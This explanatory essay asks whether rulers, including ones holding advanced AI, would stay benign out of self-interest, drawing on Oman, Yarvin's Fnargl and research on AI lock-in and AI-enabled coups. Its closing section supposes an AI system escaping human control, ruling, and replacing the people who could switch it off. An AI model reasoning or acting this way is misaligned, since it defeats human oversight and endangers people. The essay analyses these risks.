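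Elections can't explain the Gulf monarchies' generous welfare. The monarchies have far more oil per person than a country such as Nigeria, which makes generosity cheaper, but money alone doesn't explain it either. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Since both rulers stayed for decades, a long time horizon can't explain the difference.

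Eibl and Hertog's explanation is fear of revolution. When Oman found oil in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to spend much of the money on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. The rebels complained that Oman remained poor despite its oil, and by 1968 they were fighting to take over the whole country. In July 1970, after a second group had begun attacks in the north, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Oman had 3 schools that year and 68 three years later. Qaboos also kept increasing the military budget, since he had enough oil money for both. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

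British advisers pressed for this spending, so Oman alone is weak evidence. Eibl and Hertog looked for the same pattern worldwide. They took countries where a mass movement threatened to seize the central government and compared them with a weighted combination of countries that had resembled them before the threat. In oil states, such a threat led to more equal health care and education. Secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without a threat. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or where the rebels wanted to break away. Governments usually treat separatism as a military problem, and sometimes withdraw public services from the region as punishment.

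A ruler may look after people he doesn't need if he is afraid of them and can afford it. The Gulf states also show that being useful to a ruler does not guarantee his care. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the paid work, yet the most generous benefits go to citizens. A migrant builder adds more to output than a citizen without a job, but the government can deport the builder if he causes trouble.

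### What else might make him spend?

Suppose the ruler in the weaver's example also fears revolt. He has a million subjects like her, and holding power is worth 1,000 million coins to him, or 1,000 per subject. Cutting his yearly risk of removal by one percentage point is then worth 10 coins per subject. The table shows when he will spend 30 coins on each subject.

| Situation | Extra tax from each subject | Fall in removal risk if he spends | Value to him of that safety | Does he spend the 30? |
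|---|---|---|---|---|
| He needs their work | 50 | 1 point | 10 | yes |
| He doesn't need their work, but they could overthrow him | 5 | 3 points | 30 | yes |
| He doesn't need their work, and a revolt would probably fail | 5 | half a point | 5 | no |

In the second situation he gains 5 coins per subject by spending on schools and clinics. If surveillance costing 10 coins per subject would make him equally safe, he would gain 20 and choose that instead. A ruler who fears his subjects therefore protects them only while buying their goodwill is cheaper than controlling them.

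*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that gives the population exactly enough to prevent a revolution. Its example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he hoped to win over. The threat of revolution comes and goes, so people can't rely on promises made during a crisis. To keep their gains, they need lasting institutions such as the right to vote.

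von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason rulers shared power, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, since unarmed crowds have also brought down governments. *Crisis without Collapse* cites a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938 in which governments extended the vote when the danger of revolution was high.

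Von Knebel puts more weight on the need for soldiers. Rulers could raise mass armies more easily if they also granted political rights, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Elites also had a reason to support schooling, because industry needed educated workers. Von Knebel concedes that this reason was weaker for any single employer, who would have paid right away for benefits that came decades later and went mostly to others.

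Elections can protect people who don't work. Retired people in rich democracies typically receive far more in pensions and health care than they pay in tax, and politicians avoid offending them because they vote. In selectorate theory, a leader needs supporters, whether or not they have jobs, so he provides public goods even when the extra tax revenue doesn't cover their cost.

Custom also matters, because a ruler may feel bound by religion or by an old bargain between his family and his people, and because cutting a benefit people expect gives his opponents a cause. But custom does little to restrain a ruler who sees no danger in breaking it. Sultan Said, a hereditary ruler in a traditional society, left his people with almost no schools.

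### If AI does the work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the argument about oil to AI that could replace most workers. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior employees, because a firm that keeps slower, more expensive people will lose to competitors. Governments would then get their revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. Governments and companies would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, as some oil-rich rulers have.

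Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so even a rentier state has some reason to prepare its people for other work, and it still needs soldiers and officials. AI could keep improving and replace the soldiers and officials too. They also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones could detect and defeat most uprisings. They recommend building AI that helps people do their work rather than replacing them, spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

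Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because of deliberate pressure, such as voting, and partly because governments have always needed people to work, fight and carry out orders. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far. Even a dictator can't treat the population too badly as long as he recruits his police and soldiers from it, because they may refuse to obey.

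Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to democracies. A government might replace its officials and soldiers with AI because other countries were doing so, or because AI was cheaper and less corrupt. Public services could improve at first, and elections could continue. But citizens would contribute less to the state, so it would lose less by taking away their rights. Kulveit and colleagues also think that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford necessities even as the economy grew.

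*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a formal model by Acemoglu and others in which an elite can redistribute income, regulate automation or repress the population. In the model, automation and repression reinforce each other. This fits the arithmetic above, because people who have lost their jobs have more reason to rebel, while a ruler who doesn't need their work loses less by repressing them.

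### Objections and replies

When Drago and Laine posted *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that two of their examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to show what effect resources have. The objection is fair, and Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. But that comparison supports only part of the argument, because it shows both that a ruler with oil may neglect his people and that a threat can make him spend on them.

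Another reader thought that economic incentives work too slowly to matter much, and that people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine's side replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, but agreed that propaganda is a different problem, which the essays mention only in passing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress will continue without interruption. A war or a chip shortage could delay it, but a delay would not change what a ruler gains from people once machines can do their jobs.

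A further objection is that AI could let a ruler support his subjects with a much smaller share of his revenue. In the weaver's example, the ruler used to spend 30 coins on her protection and education, which was 60 percent of the tax she paid. Once he collects 205 coins from her and the machine together, 30 coins are about 15 percent of his revenue. A ruler who had slight sympathy for his subjects, or wanted their admiration, might well pay that. But she would then depend on his goodwill, which Olson's argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Her upkeep could also become more expensive if machines compete for the same land and electricity.

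AI can already do a good deal of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These projects are a small and unusual part of the economy, so the score doesn't mean that AI does 41 percent of all paid work.

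The effect on employment is much smaller so far. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Most governments still rely heavily on taxing people's work, so they have the interest in their citizens that Olson described.

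*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should use this time to pass a tax on AI use, charged on tokens, the units of text a model processes. Once they live on AI revenue, they may have no reason to pass one. The paper overstates its case by listing Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Like oil, a tax on AI would also give a government money without obliging it to spend it on anyone. Whether citizens benefited would depend on whether they could still remove a government that kept the money.

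## Would a permanent ruler who controlled advanced AI be benign out of self-interest?

In 2007 Curtis Yarvin, the blogger who drew on Hoppe's comparison of kings and politicians, imagined a ruler called Fnargl, an alien who comes to Earth because he wants gold. Nothing can hurt Fnargl, he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, and he will stay for a thousand years.

Yarvin argued that such a ruler would govern rather well. Robbing or enslaving people would shrink the economy that supplies his gold, so he would tax them at the rate that brings in the most over the thousand years and otherwise leave them alone. *Reading Moldbug* (2015), a reader's commentary on Yarvin, asks why governments forbid activities they could tax instead. A ruler who wanted only revenue, and whom nobody could overthrow, would have much less reason to forbid anything.

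This is Olson's argument without the problems of kings dying and successions being disputed. But it holds only if Fnargl has no easier way to get gold than taking it from people. Since he can kill anyone who doesn't pay, he could demand a fixed sum from each person and take everything above what they need to live, like the ruler in McGuire's model who finds a better tax.

### A country run as a company

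Yarvin hoped to give human rulers similar incentives by turning the state into a company. His essay *Against political freedom* (Moldbug, 2007), written under the name Mencius Moldbug, argues that a secure state would not need to censor anyone. It describes a state as a business that owns a country. Each share carries one vote and a fraction of the profit. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers, and the residents are the customers. He expects the managers to keep their promises because breaking them would lower the share price.

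Yarvin blamed the violence of twentieth-century dictators on their insecurity. A dictator is the strongest member of a gang, and any other member may want his place, so he has to keep using force. Yarvin thought a state with undisputed owners would not need to. It would have no elections or parties, but residents could write whatever they liked, "because the state has no reason to care."

In his main example, a property tax funds the state and a contract fixes the rate, so the managers can raise profits only by making the country a place where people will pay more to live. Without the contract, they could collect more by raising the rate, even though property prices would fall. Suppose a house is worth 100 coins a year to its occupant, and buyers want a 5 percent return after tax. If the yearly tax is 5 percent of the price, the house sells for 1,000 coins and the state collects 50. If the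 tax is 20 percent, the house sells for only 400, but the state collects 80. Managers who wanted profit would therefore raise the tax, unless somebody could hold them to the contract or the residents could leave.

In an early reply to the proposal, quoted in an Econlib post (2008), the journalist Martin Wolf wrote that a confiscatory government is just one run by profit-maximizers, and that profit-seeking needs rules and institutions to make it serve society. The post answers with Yarvin's point that a government can't tax wealth unless people create it. Another Econlib post (2008) compares a profit-maximizing government to a slave-owner who realizes that feeding and educating his slaves will earn him the best return. On this comparison, the slaves would get only as much schooling as was profitable for their owner.

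A company with tradable shares has governed a large country before. In 1765 the English East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people by most estimates, yet the company collected more land revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that the company, as a sovereign, had the same interest as the country it governed, but that its officials wanted to make their fortunes and go home. Yarvin's defenders could say that the owners lacked control over their agents, but the owners in London wanted the revenue too.

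The blogger Scott Alexander attacked Yarvin's movement in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, which he has since said needs extensive revision. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, he gives Yarvin's early proposal more credit, noting that it had two safeguards, a board that could remove the ruler and residents' freedom to move between many small city-states. Without them, the ruler would probably fail in the way dictators usually do.

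Both safeguards work by making the ruler less secure. Yarvin's chief executive behaves well because the board can dismiss him and his customers can leave, but Fnargl is supposed to behave well even though nobody can do anything to him. The plan for a corporate state therefore doesn't support the claim that a permanent ruler would be benign. In *Monarchism and fascism today*, a later defence of absolute monarchy, Yarvin says that holding a "sovereign CEO" accountable is less impossible than it looks, and that a government's purpose is to nurture and protect all its people. That is a moral aim, and pursuing it might well reduce the government's profits.

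### How could a regime become permanent?

Some researchers think that advanced AI could make a human ruler almost as secure as Fnargl. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years or more.

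Regimes change their aims today because leaders die, successors want other things, and officials reinterpret or ignore their instructions. AI systems could store a detailed account of a founder's goals, or perhaps a simulation of his mind, and keep copies in many places, comparing them to find errors. When a new question arose, the systems could consult the account or simulation and act on the answer themselves, without growing old or changing their aims. The regime could therefore keep pursuing the founder's goals long after his death.

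Finnveden and his colleagues argued that advanced AI could make a regime permanent, but they did not claim that this was likely. It would require AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, which developers can't yet guarantee. The regime would also have to be strong enough to defeat any foreign rival.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) discusses how someone might gain such power. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled those systems could rule with few human supporters. The danger would be greatest if the systems obeyed one leader whatever the law said, if their developers had secretly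 made them loyal to someone, or if only a few people had access to the most capable ones. Davidson and his colleagues recommend clear rules against these arrangements, with several independent parties checking compliance.

Yarvin had anticipated part of this. A later version of his plan, which he called Patchwork in *Unqualified Reservations*, writing as Moldbug, relies on robot armies and "cryptographic governance". Weapons would work only with codes that the shareholders control, so a general couldn't turn them against the shareholders. But this would also remove the chance that the army might side with the residents.

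AI could also make rulers less secure. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one strong enough to crush society. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch and control everyone, but if private groups adopted it faster than the government did, they might become impossible to govern.

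Whether a ruler could keep a monopoly on advanced AI may depend on how expensive it is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, capable systems seemed cheaper to build than people had thought. If anyone can run them, a ruler will find it hard to keep a monopoly. But Carvalho adds that governments may restrict powerful AI for security reasons, which could concentrate control again.

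### Would a longer horizon and no succession help?

Suppose a ruler does gain lasting control of advanced AI. The most obvious benefit for his subjects is his longer time horizon. In the earlier example, a ruler could collect 5 coins a year in tax from a mill or sell it for 100. He needed a 95 percent chance of surviving each year to leave the mill alone. If his chance is 99.9 percent and he cares about nothing else, the tax is worth 5,000 coins to him, so he has no reason to sell.

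However, permanence doesn't make a ruler patient. If he values a coin next year at only 90 percent of a coin this year, the tax is worth 50 coins to him even if he is certain to rule forever, so he sells.

Ending succession crises would also be a gain, since a king's death often led to civil war. But many bad rulers have lost power by dying. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death, and China began its market reforms two years after Mao died.

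Suppose that each new ruler is equally likely to be good or bad and reigns for twenty years. The chance of two centuries of unbroken bad rule is then about one in a thousand. If the first ruler stays for the whole two centuries, the chance is one in two. The average number of good years is the same in both cases, but a country can expect to recover from a bad ruler only if rulers are replaced.

### Would he stop fearing his subjects?

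A ruler who could not be removed would not block railways or let roads decay to protect his throne. He could also permit criticism, as Yarvin argued. These may be the largest benefits of permanence, but they depend on the ruler being perfectly safe.

Suppose a ruler collects 10 million coins a year, and a critic would raise his yearly risk of removal by 1 in 100,000. The table shows how much the critic would cost him.

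| Removal risk before the critic speaks | Cost to a perfectly patient ruler | Cost if he discounts the future at 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | 40,000 coins | 10,000 coins |
| 1 percent a year | 1 million coins | 28,000 coins |
| 0.1 percent a year | 99 million coins | 38,000 coins |
| None, whatever anyone says | nothing | nothing |

The patient ruler in the third row can expect to rule for a thousand years, like Fnargl, but he would give up almost ten years' income to silence one critic. As with risky reforms, a safer ruler has more to lose, so he becomes less tolerant as his risk falls towards zero. The ruler in the last row is the only one with no reason to care about critics. A human ruler who relied on AI would probably belong in the third row, because a rival might copy his systems, a technician might sabotage them, or the systems might stop obeying him. To stop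 worrying about critics, he would also have to believe that he was safe, which Stalin apparently never did.

AI would make it cheaper to act on such fears. If surveillance costs little, a ruler can watch everyone even for a very small gain in safety.

Subjects are also worse off when a ruler has no reason to fear them. In Grossman and Noh's model, only competition for support makes a secure ruler set taxes below the level that maximizes revenue. Oman's government began to build schools in earnest only after a rebellion.

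### Would it matter that he needed no supporters?

A ruler without human soldiers or officials would save the money that other dictators spend on their cronies. His agents would also do what he asked, whereas Leopold's soldiers and Soviet factory managers often served their own interests. Bullock and colleagues expect AI systems to reduce this problem, because they could carry out instructions more faithfully than human officials do. A ruler who wanted to make his country prosper would therefore find it easier to do so.

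But faithful agents are equally useful to a ruler with other aims. If he needs no supporters, he has no reason to provide public goods that don't increase his revenue, and no captains could depose him for breaking his word. Bullock and colleagues warn that replacing officials with a single AI system would tend to leave decisions to very few people, unless governments deliberately built in ways for others to take part.

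Human officials also protect people by not enforcing every rule. Bullock and colleagues give the example of drivers who roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. Police usually ignore this, but American regulators made Tesla recall its self-driving software in 2022 for doing the same. Under a dictator, an official who overlooks an illegal book or a late tax payment may be the only relief a subject has.

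The ruler might still need a few supporters, since someone would have to maintain the computers and power stations until machines could do that too. A few technicians with the power to shut the system down would be a very small winning coalition. He would have to keep them happy, but this would do little for anyone else.

### Would he take less?

Olson's ruler leaves people part of what they produce because they would otherwise stop producing it. AI could weaken this reason even while he still needed their work. Bullock and colleagues expect monitoring to become much cheaper, partly because a model could watch camera footage continuously, whereas today people usually review it only after a crime. A ruler could find income that people now hide. He might also be able to estimate how much each person could earn and demand a fixed sum on that basis, which they could not reduce by choosing to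 earn less.

In the earlier example, such a tax raised output without making people better off. People could use their own AI to hide what they earned, and Bullock and colleagues foresee a contest between the two sides. A ruler who controlled the most capable systems would probably win it.

AI could also make confiscation more profitable. If AI ran a seized mill as well as its owner had, the ruler in the earlier example would gain 5 coins a year instead of 1 by keeping it. He would profit if he seized more than one mill for every mill that people decided not to build, whereas before he had to seize more than five. If AI could also build new mills, he wouldn't need private investors.

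Advanced AI could help subjects most by solving the commitment problem. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AGI could let people credibly commit to future actions. A ruler might set up AI systems that enforce a limit on taxes and ignore any order from him to change it. This technology could preserve a constitution, just as it could preserve a dictator's goals for millions of years.

A ruler would no longer be an autocrat on any matter where AI systems could overrule him. A self-interested ruler would accept that limit only if he gained from his subjects' trust, for instance because he wanted them to invest. The less he depended on their investment, the less reason he would have to accept it.

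### Could a very rich ruler afford to be kind?

As the weaver's example suggested, a ruler whom AI made very rich might support his subjects out of slight goodwill rather than self-interest.

Giving 8 billion people $5,000 a year each would cost $40 trillion a year, more than a third of what the world now produces. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and prices stayed the same, the payments would cost less than a twentieth of 1 percent of world output. A ruler who cared about other people only a thousandth as much as he cared about his own projects might pay that.

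In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a sacrifice being small is no reason to make it. He imagines an AI system that captures the Sun's energy for its own use. To let Earth keep its sunlight, the system would have to give up about 0.000000045 percent of that energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would refuse.

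The comparison is a little unfair to rich people, many of whom give away much more than $77. The governments of rich countries also give money to foreigners, who can't vote for them. In 2024 they spent about a third of 1 percent of national income on foreign aid, although some of it served their own interests. Slight goodwill towards strangers is evidently common. But Yudkowsky is right that the goodwill has to exist already, because wealth alone does not create it.

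Some rulers haven't had even that much goodwill. Equatorial Guinea's ruler could easily have paid for vaccines and clean water with his oil money, yet many children there still died. The Gulf monarchies' treatment of migrant workers suggests that a ruler's goodwill may extend only to the people he regards as his own.

Carvalho doubts that goodwill would last. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he knew his steward, his butcher and his blacksmith, and custom bound him to them. Owners of advanced AI could have robots make everything they wanted and might rarely meet anyone outside their own circle. Carvalho thinks this separation would wear away the empathy and shared identity that make people care about one another. He presents this as part of an unlikely worst case, but the argument applies to any ruler who no longer deals with his subjects.

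A very wealthy ruler who slightly disliked some religion or ethnic group could also persecute it without noticing the expense. Under Olson's theory, a selfish ruler at least loses revenue when he kills or expels productive people.

The best argument for relying on a ruler's goodwill is that he might make it permanent. If he cared about his subjects when he came to power, he could instruct his AI systems to keep providing for them even if he later changed his mind. His subjects would then be safe for as long as the systems worked, but only because he had cared about them at the start.

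### What if the ruler were an AI system?

An AI system that escaped human control might itself become the ruler. In some ways it would fit Olson's theory better than any king, because it need not die, could be extremely patient, and might have no taste for luxury, flattery or revenge.

But its aims might have nothing to do with what people produce. Fnargl, too, is a stranger with a single aim that means little to human beings. He looks after people because he needs them to get gold. If he had machines that could mine it more cheaply, he would no longer have that reason to look after people, and he might want the land and energy they were using.

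Trade wouldn't necessarily protect people from such a ruler. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares relying on trade to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. He might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from it, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade their work for sunlight only if the AI system couldn't get the same work done with fewer resources.

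An AI ruler might still be kind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a system that cared even very slightly about the creatures around it might spare them, since doing so would take so few of its resources. It could acquire this concern from training on human writing or from deliberate efforts by its developers. A system that cared about people in the right way might even be a better ruler than a human. But slight concern could also take forms that people would hate, such as keeping a few of them alive as specimens.

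At first, an AI ruler would probably need people to run its power stations and make its chips, so it would have Olson's reason to keep them healthy and at work. But because those people could also switch it off or build a rival, a patient system would have reason to replace them with machines as soon as it could.
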